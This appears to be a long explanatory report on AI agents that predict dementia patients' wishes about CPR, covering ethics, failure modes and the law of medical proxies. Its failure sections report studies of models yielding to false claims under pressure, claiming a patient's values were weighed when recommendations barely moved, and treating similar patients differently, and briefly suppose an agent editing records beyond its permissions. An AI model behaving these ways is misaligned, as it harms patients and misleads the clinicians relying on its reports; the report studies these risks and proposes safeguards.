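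How much a patient's present happiness counts against an old refusal depends on why the person refused. If Mr Dunne said "I'd be miserable", he made a forecast, and his happiness at 83 may show that it was wrong. But if he said "I don't want my granddaughter to remember me like that", his happiness isn't evidence against his reason. An agent that records only the word "no" can't tell which case applies.

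### The earlier man and the present patient

Suppose Mr Dunne's record contained a plain refusal. At 76 he told the agent, "If I get dementia and somebody has to wash me, don't restart my heart." Somebody now has to wash him, and he sings while she does it. He likes ice cream and the blackbird outside his window. He is delighted when his granddaughter visits, although he calls her by his sister's name. He doesn't remember the refusal and couldn't follow it if his daughter read it to him.

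In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar patient, a woman with Alzheimer's disease named Margo. A medical student had written that she seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors would owe her if, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had Alzheimer's.

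He thought they should treat the document as binding. People have experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, and critical interests, which concern whether their life goes well by their own standards. A man may want to be a good father or never to depend on others, and he still has these interests while he is asleep. Mr Dunne's refusal was a judgment about how his whole life should go, including its end. Dementia took away his ability to form a new judgment of that kind, so the old one is the only one he has. On this view, a doctor who sets it aside because Mr Dunne is singing gives more weight to his last two years than to the previous eighty.

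Dworkin also thought that we should respect people's choices to let them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, and not only because they know what is good for them. Adults are allowed to smoke, for example, even when they know it's bad for them. Mr Dunne could still shape his life in this way at 76 but no longer can. Dworkin allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo, but insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy.

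In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the law professor Rebecca Dresser argued against Dworkin that the decision should serve the patient as he is now. He gains nothing he can recognise when others honour convictions he has forgotten, and he may lose a life he is enjoying. She also doubted that most people see their life as a story that needs the right ending, since many take things as they come. People who sign directives may also know little about dementia. A surgeon has to explain an operation before a patient agrees to it, but people can refuse future treatment without anyone explaining what they are giving up. By the time they learn what dementia is like, they can no longer revise the directive.

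Dresser also raised the more radical possibility that the man who signed the refusal no longer exists, if dementia has destroyed enough of the memories and attitudes that connected him to his past. He would then have had no right to refuse treatment for somebody else. Hardly anyone accepts what would follow from this. Mr Dunne's daughter, for example, doesn't think her father's pension now goes to a different person. Dresser's argument doesn't depend on the claim, because the man in the bed has interests now even if he is the same man who signed.

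Her point about ignorance is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. A man who nursed his wife through ten years of dementia knows a good deal about what he is refusing. Defenders of Dworkin can add that people marry and have children without knowing how it will change them, and others still hold them to those decisions.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged Dworkin on different grounds in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely want them, even when they can no longer plan how to act on those values. If Mr Dunne saves his biscuit for his granddaughter and says that she ought to have it, he is acting on a conviction. His present wishes may then deserve some of the authority that Dworkin gave only to his earlier ones.

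Earp and colleagues intend their predictor to estimate the wishes a patient held when last autonomous, which is closer to Dworkin's view. But they also say that clinicians should ask about the patient's present attitudes, both as clues to those earlier wishes and because present attitudes may matter in their own right.

On CPR, the two sides will often agree. Dresser's argument is strongest when treatment would return the patient to a life he enjoys, as antibiotics might for a contented man with pneumonia. CPR seldom does that for someone as frail as Mr Dunne. It would probably fail, and even if it restarted his heart, he might wake on a ventilator with broken ribs, unable to understand why. His present interests may therefore favour a DNR order as much as his old refusal does. The conflict would be much sharper for a patient like Margo, who was in her fifties, if her heart were otherwise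 healthy and CPR had a fair chance of returning her to her books and painting.

While Mr Dunne is well, an agent could ask him, "If you had dementia and seemed happy, would you still want us to follow this refusal?" If he says no, the recorded refusal has an exception that even Dworkin could accept. If he says yes, nobody can later claim that he hadn't thought of it. Dresser could reply that this is one more instruction from a man who has never had dementia, but it is still far better evidence than no answer.

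### Three agents with the same record

Suppose nobody asked him. The ward doctor consults one of three agents, each of which has his refusal and access to the nursing notes.

| Agent | What the doctor receives | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats | The refusal, with its date | Applies it even if he refused only because he expected to be miserable |
| Revises | A new estimate of what he would want | May turn signs of contentment into a wish for CPR |
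| Repeats and flags | The refusal, plus a note that he now seems content | Leaves the decision to people who may be absent or disagree |

The first agent is predictable, and nobody can talk it out of following what the patient said. It suits a patient who feared that his family would lose their nerve. But it would be just as rigid about a request for treatment. If he had asked for CPR at 76 and now spent his days frightened and pulling at his drip, the agent would still request CPR.

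The revising agent has to infer what his behaviour means, and small errors add up. Say his refusal makes it 90% likely that he would still refuse, or odds of 9 to 1. Say also that people like him seem cheerful on 70% of days if they would still refuse and on 80% if they would now accept. One cheerful day should barely matter, since it lowers the chance of refusal only to about 89%. But if the agent treats 30 cheerful days as independent pieces of evidence, the odds become

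9 × (0.7 / 0.8)³⁰ ≈ 0.16

and the chance that he would refuse drops to 14%. A month of notes reading "pleasant and settled" would have reversed his decision, although they may show little more than that he has a sunny temperament and a kind nurse. The agent also needs to know whose view it is estimating. Contentment may be excellent evidence of how he feels today and poor evidence of what he would have said at 76. One participant in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* saw the difficulty of judging from the inside: "Maybe I got dementia, I don't even know my pain."

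The third agent separates what the patient said from the evidence that he has changed. It might report that he refused CPR at 76 without giving a reason, and that he now appears to enjoy most days. His daughter and the doctor then have to weigh the two, and relatives don't always do this consistently. Duke-NUS describes interviews with 26 caregivers of people with severe dementia. Most said their overall goal was not to extend life, but 45% of that group would still have chosen CPR.

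Too many flags can also do harm, because staff will stop reading them if every smile produces an alert. Mr Dunne could specify in advance which behaviour should trigger a flag, such as repeatedly asking for treatment or fighting it off. He also has to decide what happens while a conflict is unresolved, because his heart may stop before anyone has discussed it. A reasonable rule is that a clear advance refusal stands until then, unless he said that contentment should cancel it. Such behaviour may or may not have legal force, but if the agent concealed it, his doctor would know less than his nurse about how he is behaving.

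### An agent that grows old with its user

The ACPAgent paper distinguishes static advocacy, in which an agent repeats someone's preferences without adapting them, from active advocacy, in which it argues for the person and may evolve alongside them. But an agent could argue hard without evolving, as a barrister can for a client whose instructions never change. Mr Dunne might want an agent that presses his refusal on a reluctant doctor without ever rewriting it.

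The participant who imagined a "buddy" but trusted fixed documents more wanted the buddy to adapt, because priorities are different at 60 and her relatives' lives would change too. Her children had grown up and she felt ready to let nature take its course, but a younger mother in her workshop did not feel ready. Others pointed out that treatments improve, so an illness that is terminal today may not be terminal in a few years.

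Her wish for a "buddy" and her trust in fixed documents make sense at different times. While she has capacity, the agent can suggest changes and she can reject them. Once she loses capacity, nobody can tell the agent if its changes misrepresent her. It should therefore stop revising its record of her values when clinicians certify the loss, and start again only if she recovers. It can still consider new medical facts. If she had refused CPR because her cancer was incurable, and a new drug could now cure it, the agent should report that the reason for her refusal no longer holds.

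### When the model changes and the patient does not

An agent can also change while its user stays the same. The company that runs its language model may update or withdraw it, and a new model may draw a different conclusion from the same record. On the night of the pneumonia, the agent's highest estimate that Mr Dunne would refuse CPR was 80%, and one wording of the question gave only 40%. If a newer model gave 82% for every wording, the estimate would pass the threshold he had set and the agent would recommend a DNR order, although he had said nothing new.

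ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service for developers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before the ACPAgent researchers presented their paper, but announced no change for developers at that time. Mr Dunne would need his agent to work for at least seven years. Even if the model's name stayed the same, its behaviour might change, since OpenAI had released several dated versions of GPT-4o.

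One safeguard is to freeze the version of the model that he tested. A hospital can store its own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but if a model runs only on a company's servers, the hospital depends on the company to keep it available. The developer also has to fix the prompt and the settings that control randomness, because many systems generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently twice. A frozen model keeps its old mistakes and outdated medical information, so the doctor would have to supply current survival figures.

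Retesting after every change to the model avoids some of these problems, if the testers look beyond the total score. The old and new models might each match 17 of the 20 answers that Mr Dunne left for this purpose. If they got different ones wrong, they would give different answers in six scenarios. Somebody should read those six, particularly any that resemble his present illness. If the two models give different answers about CPR for him now, the agent should make no recommendation, because he can't say which answer reflects his wishes.

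The written record is the most durable source of the patient's wishes, and the last resort. If the agent summarises those wishes afresh each time, its account can change even when the record doesn't, because a new model may drop a condition or strengthen a doubtful remark. The developer should therefore keep the record itself in a file that any doctor can open without the agent. If the company closes, the doctor loses the agent's estimate for situations the patient never discussed, but she can still read what he said about his brother and the ventilator.

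## What can go wrong when the patient can no longer object?

While Mr Dunne was well, he could correct the agent's mistakes. On the ward he can't, so other people have to notice if it misjudges his situation, gives his values too little weight or changes its answer under pressure from a relative. Researchers have demonstrated several of these failures, including biased recommendations and answers that changed under pressure. The evidence comes from other medical AI systems because, according to Refolo and colleagues, nobody had built a working preference predictor for clinical use by early 2025. Other failures, such as a forged record or a threshold set to suit an insurer, are plausible but untested.

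### The agent has the wrong facts

An agent can apply Mr Dunne's wishes correctly and still recommend the wrong thing, because it relies on the doctor's prognosis. Suppose he wants CPR if he has at least a 10% chance of going home. The real chance is 15%, but the doctor enters 5%, so the agent recommends a DNR order. If his heart stops, he dies without CPR, and his death seems to confirm the doctor's estimate.

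Hospital data can build this mistake into a model. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients whose hearts stop, 60 have DNR orders, and CPR would have saved six of them. The other 40 receive CPR, and eight survive.

| How someone calculates the survival rate | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Survivors among all 100 patients | 8% |
| Survivors among the 40 who received CPR | 20% |
| Survivors if all 100 had received CPR | 14% |

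A model trained on the first figure would be too pessimistic and lead to more DNR orders, which would make the next set of data look even worse. The second figure would be too optimistic for patients like those who had DNR orders. As a safeguard, the agent could show the doctor the 10% tipping point, and a second doctor could estimate Mr Dunne's chance without seeing the first estimate. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10%, the agent shouldn't make a recommendation.

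A missing entry is harder to spot than a wrong number. If the hospital's copy lacks Mr Dunne's remark that ten days on a ventilator would be all right, his earlier remark still reads like a complete and heartfelt refusal. If the entries were numbered, the central register that shows whether his agent is valid could also hold the number of his latest entry, so that staff could check that their copy is complete.

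Some cases will be unlike anything the patient considered. Suppose he has a DNR order because he refused CPR when his heart failure reached its last stage, and then he chokes on toast. Clearing his airway and restarting his heart might return him to the condition he was in before he choked, but a nurse has only seconds to decide whether the order applies. During set-up, the agent should ask the patient about sudden, reversible accidents like this, and the doctor should write his answer on the order.

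### The agent gives his values too little weight

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much four language models changed their recommendations when a patient stated a preference. Each model read two short cases based on American care notes, one involving chemotherapy and the other chest discomfort. Basu paired each case with each of 12 patient statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and with a note that the patient had stated no preference, which made 104 trials across the four models. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

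| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Change when the patient put a longer life first | Change when the patient put quality of life first | Preferences that moved the rating the expected way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 5 of 8 |

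The last column covers the eight statements for which Basu had predicted a direction. Across all 12 statements, the average change ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. This is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change, which is four points. Basu reports 3% to 7%, but divided by the length of the scale twice.

A small change in a rating can be reasonable, since a preference for cheaper treatment shouldn't much affect the care of someone with chest pain. It can also reflect the limits of the scale, because a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point. It is more worrying that the models' outputs always stated that the patient's values had been acknowledged, however little the ratings changed. A statement in an agent's output that Mr Dunne's wishes were considered is therefore poor evidence that they affected its recommendation.

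The study is a small pilot that ran each case once. Nobody checked the models' ratings against a doctor's, and neither case concerned CPR. If the pattern extends to CPR, a hospital's choice of model could determine the recommendation for a patient whose record is unclear, because the models started from different positions.

Basu also tested six modified prompts for GPT-5.2 on the chest discomfort case, and none made a statistically significant difference. Two raised the number of expected changes from four to five out of eight. One of these had the model score each treatment against several criteria, including fit with the patient's values, and the other had it state its default position first. A third prompt, which had the model list the patient's values before answering, slightly reduced the average change.

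Developers could test an agent more directly by replacing Mr Dunne's statement with its opposite and running the case again. If the estimate barely changes, his statement had little effect on it. The doctor should then set the recommendation aside and read the record herself.

### The agent treats similar patients differently

The closest evidence on bias comes from Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*. In July 2024 they tested GPT-4o on 84 pairs of scenarios about matters such as pain relief and advance care planning. The patients in each pair differed only in age, ethnicity, diagnosis or a combination of these. In one pair, GPT-4o recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient who were dying in pain, but suggested addressing fears of addiction only for the Hispanic patient.

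Three palliative care doctors graded the answers and identified bias in 26% of their ratings. Their most common concern was that an answer might lead someone to withhold care. The doctors often disagreed. According to the study's 2025 preprint, at least one doctor saw bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did in only 15%. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o had this problem, but weak evidence of how common it was. Newer models may behave differently.

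Income can affect recommendations too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social descriptions. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as high-income, although the medical details were the same.

In another test, the bias favoured patients with lower status. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 model make 30,618 choices between two patients competing for scarce places, such as an early specialist appointment. The instructions said both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. After adjusting for the order in which the patients appeared, they estimated that the model would choose an Indigenous patient over an otherwise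 identical white one 81% of the time, and someone with a high-status job over an hourly worker 31% of the time. The model chose the patient who appeared first in 77% of all comparisons.

We therefore cannot assume we know which group an agent will disadvantage. Neither Akhras's team nor Gandhi and Balas varied disability, which is a serious gap for patients like Mr Dunne. The survey experiment by Nicholas and colleagues suggested that people may ignore a patient's wishes because he has dementia, and an agent could repeat that error.

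Age is a difficult case because it has a legitimate use. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* describes a tool based on the choices of 36 intensive care doctors, each of whom decided whether to continue life support in 25 hypothetical cases. Age was among the factors that mattered most, along with the patient's values and frailty. Mr Dunne's age affects his chance of surviving CPR, but the doctor's survival estimate already reflects that. An agent that also treats his being 83 as a reason for a DNR order counts his age twice.

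Developers can test for this by keeping the record and prognosis the same and changing only the patient's age, ethnicity, disability or income. If the record contains a clear statement about CPR, the recommendation should stay the same. Deleting these details from the prompt is a weaker safeguard, because a model may infer them from the patient's address, religion or writing style.

### Someone presses the agent to change its answer

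Suppose the agent recommends a DNR order and Mr Dunne's nephew types that his uncle wanted "everything done". Language models often adopt a user's claim when challenged like this, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical questions in 1.2 million trials. After a model had answered correctly, one challenge with a false claim made it adopt the claim 7.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the claim was part of the original question. An earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite pattern, so the effect of timing may differ between models.

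The models changed their answers to agree with self-described physicians in 9.0% of the follow-up challenges and with laypeople in 5.1%. A ward doctor who disagreed with Mr Dunne's refusal might therefore change the agent's answer partly by mentioning her job. Putting the correct answer in the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so access to Mr Dunne's record may not be enough to keep an agent following it.

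A family may also keep pressing the agent. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients demanded unnecessary scans, antibiotics or opioids from 19 models over ten rounds of conversation. Two models never agreed and one always did. Six agreed in more than half of their conversations. Frightened pleas, supposed research findings and plain persistence worked about equally well, and newer or larger models were not consistently more resistant. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found that instructing models to resist pressure helped several of them but did not eliminate unsafe agreement.

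These tests involved medical facts and patients' requests, not relatives arguing about CPR. A false medical claim contradicts known evidence, but the nephew may be telling the truth about his uncle. An agent that ignored him completely could miss something important, as it would if it ignored what Frank knows about the brother.

The agent should therefore produce its recommendation from the record before anyone at the bedside argues with it, and keep that version on the screen. It can display the nephew's claim separately, with his name and the date, for the daughter and doctor to weigh. Hospitals should also choose a model that has done well in tests of sustained pressure, since a high score on medical knowledge doesn't predict how well a model will do in those tests.

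### People trust the answer too much or too little

Automation bias can mislead even experts. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

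Good advice can still improve decisions overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. Citations made them more likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. Those who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

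Whether such persuasive advice helps depends on how accurate the agent is. Let *h* be the accuracy of the daughter alone and *a* the accuracy of the agent. Let *r* be the share of correct advice she adopts when she was wrong, and *s* the share of her own correct answers she keeps when the agent is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, if their mistakes are unrelated, her final accuracy is

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*s* + (1 − *h*)*ar*

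Suppose she is right 70% of the time and responds to advice as the physicians did.

| Agent's accuracy | Her accuracy without citations | Her accuracy with citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 77% | 79% |
| 60% | 74% | 66% |

With the weaker agent, the citations make her less accurate than she would be alone. Even with the better agent, she abandons a correct answer in about 9% of cases instead of 1%. Relatives may respond differently from physicians, but dated quotations from Mr Dunne could easily have the same persuasive effect. The quotations are still worth showing because they let people check the agent's work. The agent should put the strongest entry against its recommendation beside the strongest entry for it.

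People can also trust an agent too little, as the proxies in Thiha's study often did. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. If the agent gets the name of Mr Dunne's brother wrong, his daughter might dismiss a refusal he really made.

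Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that found no detectable differences between doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. However, that analysis looked for systematic changes across many notes, so it could have missed a few doctors who followed bad advice. Evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

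The best-supported safeguard is for the daughter and the doctor to write down their own answers before they see the agent's. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The ACPAgent study showed that some over-reliance remains, but if the daughter's answer changes, the doctor can ask her which entry persuaded her.

### Someone gains from one answer

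Conflicts of interest are a plausible danger, but no study has yet measured them in these agents. An insurer that pays for intensive care saves money if fewer patients receive CPR, while a hospital that charges for each day of intensive care may gain if more do. The savings that supporters hope predictors will bring also give an owner a reason to bias the system.

The owner could change an agent's recommendations without changing anybody's recorded wishes. Suppose the agent estimates each patient's probability of refusing CPR, and its estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Lowering the default threshold for recommending a DNR order from 80% to 70% would produce 100 more recommendations per 1,000 patients, each with a plausible explanation and genuine quotations. Patients who set their own threshold have some protection if the software logs any change to it. For everyone else, the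 developer should publish the default, and an outside body should approve changes to it and compare recommendations between insurers.

Relatives also have interests in the decision. An heir might want Mr Dunne to die soon, and someone living on his pension might want him kept alive. Either could sit beside him during set-up and suggest answers, or add a forged letter to his file later. Ping's team found that models were more likely to accept a false claim when fabricated sources came with the original question, but less likely when the sources came after the model had answered. A forgery already in the file when the doctor consults the agent may therefore be especially dangerous.

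Software can make later changes to the record detectable. It gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the fingerprint before it:

*f*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *f*ₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if even one letter of its input changes. If someone alters the remark about the ventilator, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A forger who controls the whole file could recalculate the fingerprints, so the central register should keep its own copy of the latest one. Fingerprints can't detect a lie that someone entered under Mr Dunne's name in the first place. A witness at set-up gives better protection against that.

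The risk of a leak could also affect decisions about CPR. Mr Dunne's record may contain his religious doubts, or his fear that his daughter will give in to the rest of the family. If he expects others to read it, he may leave out the reason that would have settled a difficult case. The agent should therefore keep only what it needs for treatment decisions, and Mr Dunne should be able to hide remarks about particular people from those people.

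The agent itself might also exceed its permissions, for instance by changing an entry that only Mr Dunne may change. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving the agent read-only access to Mr Dunne's record and no means of writing a DNR order.

### One mistake reaches many patients

Human proxies make many mistakes, but mostly separate ones. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of receiving a DNR order they would not have wanted. The expected number of mistakes is 50, whether people or a model make them. How far the total is likely to vary from that depends on ρ, the correlation between mistakes in any two cases:

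standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

Suppose a model makes decisions for 1,000 patients, with a 5% chance of a mistake for each. If the mistakes are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about 7 and will usually be between 36 and 64. A correlation of only 0.1 between mistakes raises the standard deviation to about 69. The model might do better than people most of the time, but one bad update could harm hundreds of patients before anyone noticed. The mistakes may also fall on the same kind of patient, such as everyone who once said they dreaded being a burden.

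Asking the same model again offers little protection against a mistake, because it will usually give the same answer. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe et al., 2026) tested five models on 60 ethical dilemmas, three times each. The models gave the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A second model is a better check but not an independent one, since any two models agreed 79% of the time on average. The study didn't define correct answers, so it didn't measure how often two models are wrong together. But if two models were each right 80% of the time and agreed 79% of the time, both would be wrong in 9.5% of cases, compared with 4% if their mistakes were unrelated.

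A developer can correct a shared fault for everyone at once, but someone has to find it first. A hospital could introduce each update on one ward before the others, and investigate if DNR recommendations suddenly rise for a particular group. It also needs a list of every patient whose order relied on the agent, because switching off a faulty agent would leave those orders in the notes. A doctor would have to review each one before the patient's heart stopped.

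## Could an AI agent lawfully act as a proxy, and who would answer for its mistakes?

England and Wales, Singapore and the American states discussed here all allow only human adults to act as proxies, so an AI agent could not lawfully decide about CPR for Mr Dunne. But the statements he recorded with it can count as evidence of his wishes, and sometimes as instructions that his doctors must follow. If a fault in the agent led to a wrongful DNR order, his family would most likely sue the doctor and the hospital, but they might get no compensation even if everyone accepted that the order was a mistake.

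### The proxy has to be a person

In England and Wales, a patient can give someone a lasting power of attorney to make medical decisions. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires this attorney to be "an individual who has reached 18". A trust corporation, a company that manages other people's assets, can be an attorney for property but not for health. A document that breaks these rules "confers no authority" (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA s9 text*), so a form naming an AI agent would have no effect. A court can appoint a deputy instead, but a deputy for health must also be an adult and must consent to the appointment (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA 2005 s19*). Singapore's Mental Capacity Act follows the English one closely, but sets the minimum age at 21.

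Each U.S. state has its own law on medical proxies. The Uniform Law Commission drafts model laws for states to adopt, and its current model for medical proxies is the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*. Delaware adopted it in 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024). Utah's version, the *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* in the Utah Code, took effect in January 2026. In May, Medical Futility Blog's *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026) reported that a third state, Oklahoma, had enacted a version.

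The Uniform Act calls an appointed proxy an "agent", which here does not mean software. The agent must be an "individual", which the Act defines as an adult or emancipated minor. Elsewhere the Act uses the broader word "person", which includes companies, so the drafters could have opened the role to non-humans. Nebraska's definition, quoted by Counsel Stack, explicitly requires "a natural person".

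New York's Family Health Care Decisions Act covers patients who have not appointed a proxy. *Health care decisions for adult patients by surrogates* (New York State Senate, 2020) lists the possible surrogates in order: a court-appointed guardian, the spouse or partner, adult children, parents, siblings and a close friend.

Mr Dunne might try to get round these rules by appointing his daughter and telling her to do whatever the agent recommends. In England she would still have to decide in his best interests. Under the Uniform Act she would owe him reasonable care and diligence, so she could not approve a recommendation she had good reason to think was wrong. Utah lets patients give instructions about how others should make a decision, so he could require her to consult the agent there, but whether he could require her to obey it is untested.

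### What binds a doctor on CPR

The systems differ more in how much power they give a human proxy or a written refusal.

| Question | England and Wales | Singapore | Uniform Act | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a patient refuse CPR in advance? | Yes, in a signed and witnessed document stating that it applies even if life is at risk | Only in a statutory directive, which applies when a terminally ill patient is about to die | Yes, in writing or orally | Yes, in writing, or orally in hospital before two witnesses |
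| Can a proxy refuse it? | Yes, if the power of attorney expressly covers life-sustaining treatment | No | Yes, following the patient's wishes | Yes, if the patient's condition meets legal tests |
| Who decides if there is nobody? | The doctor, who must normally consult an independent advocate unless the decision is urgent | The doctor | Usually a court-appointed guardian; in Utah, possibly an outside physician | A court, or two clinicians if the patient is about to die |
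| What if present behaviour conflicts with a refusal? | Conduct clearly inconsistent with the refusal can invalidate it | The patient can revoke a directive by any form of communication before a witness | Any clear act can revoke it, unless the patient lacks capacity to revoke | The patient's objection to a proxy's decision normally prevails unless a court finds incapacity |

Singapore's rules matter because the ACPAgent team works there. Some participants wanted a legal proxy that could uphold their wishes against their family, but in Singapore even a person the patient has appointed doesn't have that power over life-sustaining treatment. An advance care plan there guides the doctor but doesn't bind her. If Mr Dunne were in a Singapore hospital with treatable pneumonia, his doctor would decide about CPR in his best interests, taking his earlier statements into account.

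Patients can refuse CPR much more easily than they can insist on it. English courts have held that patients cannot require a doctor to give treatment that she considers clinically inappropriate. The Uniform Act allows doctors to refuse care that conflicts with generally accepted standards, which includes medically ineffective care under the official comments. A hospital that refuses on these grounds must tell the patient or proxy and try to arrange a transfer. Meanwhile, it must provide life-sustaining care consistent with accepted standards. In Utah, it must do so for at least ten days if no transfer is possible. Even an accurate report from an agent that a patient wants CPR would therefore not settle whether he receives it.

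In New York, a patient's own refusal has more force than his proxy's. Mr Dunne's daughter could refuse CPR for him only in two situations. In one, CPR would be an extraordinary burden and he would be permanently unconscious or expected to die within six months. In the other, he would have an irreversible or incurable condition, and CPR would cause so much suffering that it would be inhumane or extraordinarily burdensome. In both, a second clinician would have to confirm the medical findings. If he had already refused CPR in writing, the hospital would not need her consent. A refusal he had only spoken to his agent at home would not count as his decision, but his daughter would still have to consider it when she decided.

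### Patients with no proxy

The Uniform Act leaves fewer patients unrepresented than a rule that recognises only relatives, because its list of possible proxies ends with any adult who has shown special care for the patient and knows the patient's values. If Mr Dunne had appointed nobody and had no family who could be reached, his friend Frank could decide for him.

Without Frank, Utah law allows the doctor in charge to designate another physician to decide. The hospital's ethics committee must agree, and the designated physician cannot be treating the patient or working under the doctor who chose her. She must follow any of the patient's wishes she can reasonably discover. This is close to having a clinician from outside the team check the agent's evidence, and it gives that clinician clear authority.

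New York is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Health care decisions for adult patients without surrogates* (2020), the hospital must find out and record what it reasonably can about the patient's wishes. But clinicians can withhold life-sustaining treatment without going to court only if two of them agree that the patient will die imminently even with treatment, and that giving it would violate accepted medical standards. Mr Dunne may recover from pneumonia, so his doctors could not write a DNR order based only on an agent's estimate that he was 95% likely to refuse CPR. A written refusal in his own words could be enough. New York therefore gives an agent's estimate the least effect for the patients to whom it might be most useful.

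These laws also try to keep people with a conflict of interest out of the role. The Uniform Act bars a nursing home's owners and employees from being a resident's default proxy unless they are family, and New York has a similar rule for hospital staff. An AI agent owned by the nursing home would create the same conflict, but these rules wouldn't apply to it because software is not a proxy. The Uniform Law Commission also rejected giving doctors wide discretion to choose among possible proxies, partly because they could choose someone who shared their views. A hospital could likewise choose an AI agent whose recommendations matched its own views.

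### Using the agent's record as evidence

The most obvious opening for an agent in English law is the definition of best interests. According to Cheshire East Council's summary, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever decides should take account of the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The statute gives particular importance to relevant written statements that the person made while he had capacity. Mr Dunne's typed remark about his brother's three weeks on a ventilator is such a statement, and the doctor would have to consider it if she could reasonably find it. The extract in *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), a copy from the east London NHS trust ELFT, shows that an attorney has the same duties.

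That remark is evidence but not a binding refusal, because he did not sign it before a witness or state that it applied even if his life was at risk. When he gave a clear refusal, an agent could easily produce the document he needed and tell him who had to sign it.

The Uniform Act goes further. Under the Act, a patient's instruction can be a direction about his goals or wishes, "whether or not in a record", so a sentence he typed or spoke to the agent might bind his doctors directly. A court cannot reject a directive just because it is electronic. His daughter must also follow wishes that she knows or can reasonably discover, so she could breach her duty if she knew about the agent's record and refused to look at it.

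The same flexibility creates a risk, because in Utah a later instruction revokes an earlier one where they conflict. Suppose Mr Dunne carefully wrote down a refusal of CPR at 76, then two years later told the agent during a practice scenario that he might "give it a go". If that was an instruction, it may have cancelled the refusal, but if he was only thinking aloud, the refusal stands. The agent should ask him at the time whether he means to replace the refusal.

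A new inference that the agent makes on the night of the pneumonia has weaker legal standing. He never stated or approved it, so it is not his instruction under the Uniform Act or his written statement under English law, and it binds nobody by itself. A doctor may consider it alongside other evidence, but courts have not yet established how much weight a model's estimate deserves. In a state with the Uniform Act, doctors must generally follow a proxy's reasonable interpretation of the patient's instructions. His daughter could therefore give the inference legal effect there if she read the entries and agreed with it.

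### When the patient seems to disagree

The law gives some weight to what Mr Dunne does now, even though he cannot decide about CPR. The Uniform Act treats the capacity to revoke an instruction as separate from the capacity to make the medical decision, and it presumes that he can revoke until a clinician or court finds otherwise. A finding only that he cannot decide about CPR might therefore leave him able to cancel his refusal. If nobody knows his wishes, his proxy must give "primary consideration" to what he communicates now, with or without words.

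He can also object to a finding that he lacks capacity. A second clinician can usually confirm the finding, but Utah makes an exception when a patient asks for life-sustaining treatment and others want to use the finding to withhold it. If he kept saying "save me", two clinicians' findings would not be enough to overrule him, and someone would normally have to go to court, although emergencies have a separate exception. In New York, a clinician must confirm that the patient still lacks capacity before following a later decision to withhold life-sustaining treatment, and a second clinician must agree, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-C*.

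England's Mental Capacity Act does not specify whether conduct after a loss of capacity can be "clearly inconsistent" with an earlier refusal of treatment. If it can, a patient who repeatedly asks for treatment is much more likely to meet that test than one who sings while a carer washes him.

### When the agent is clinical software

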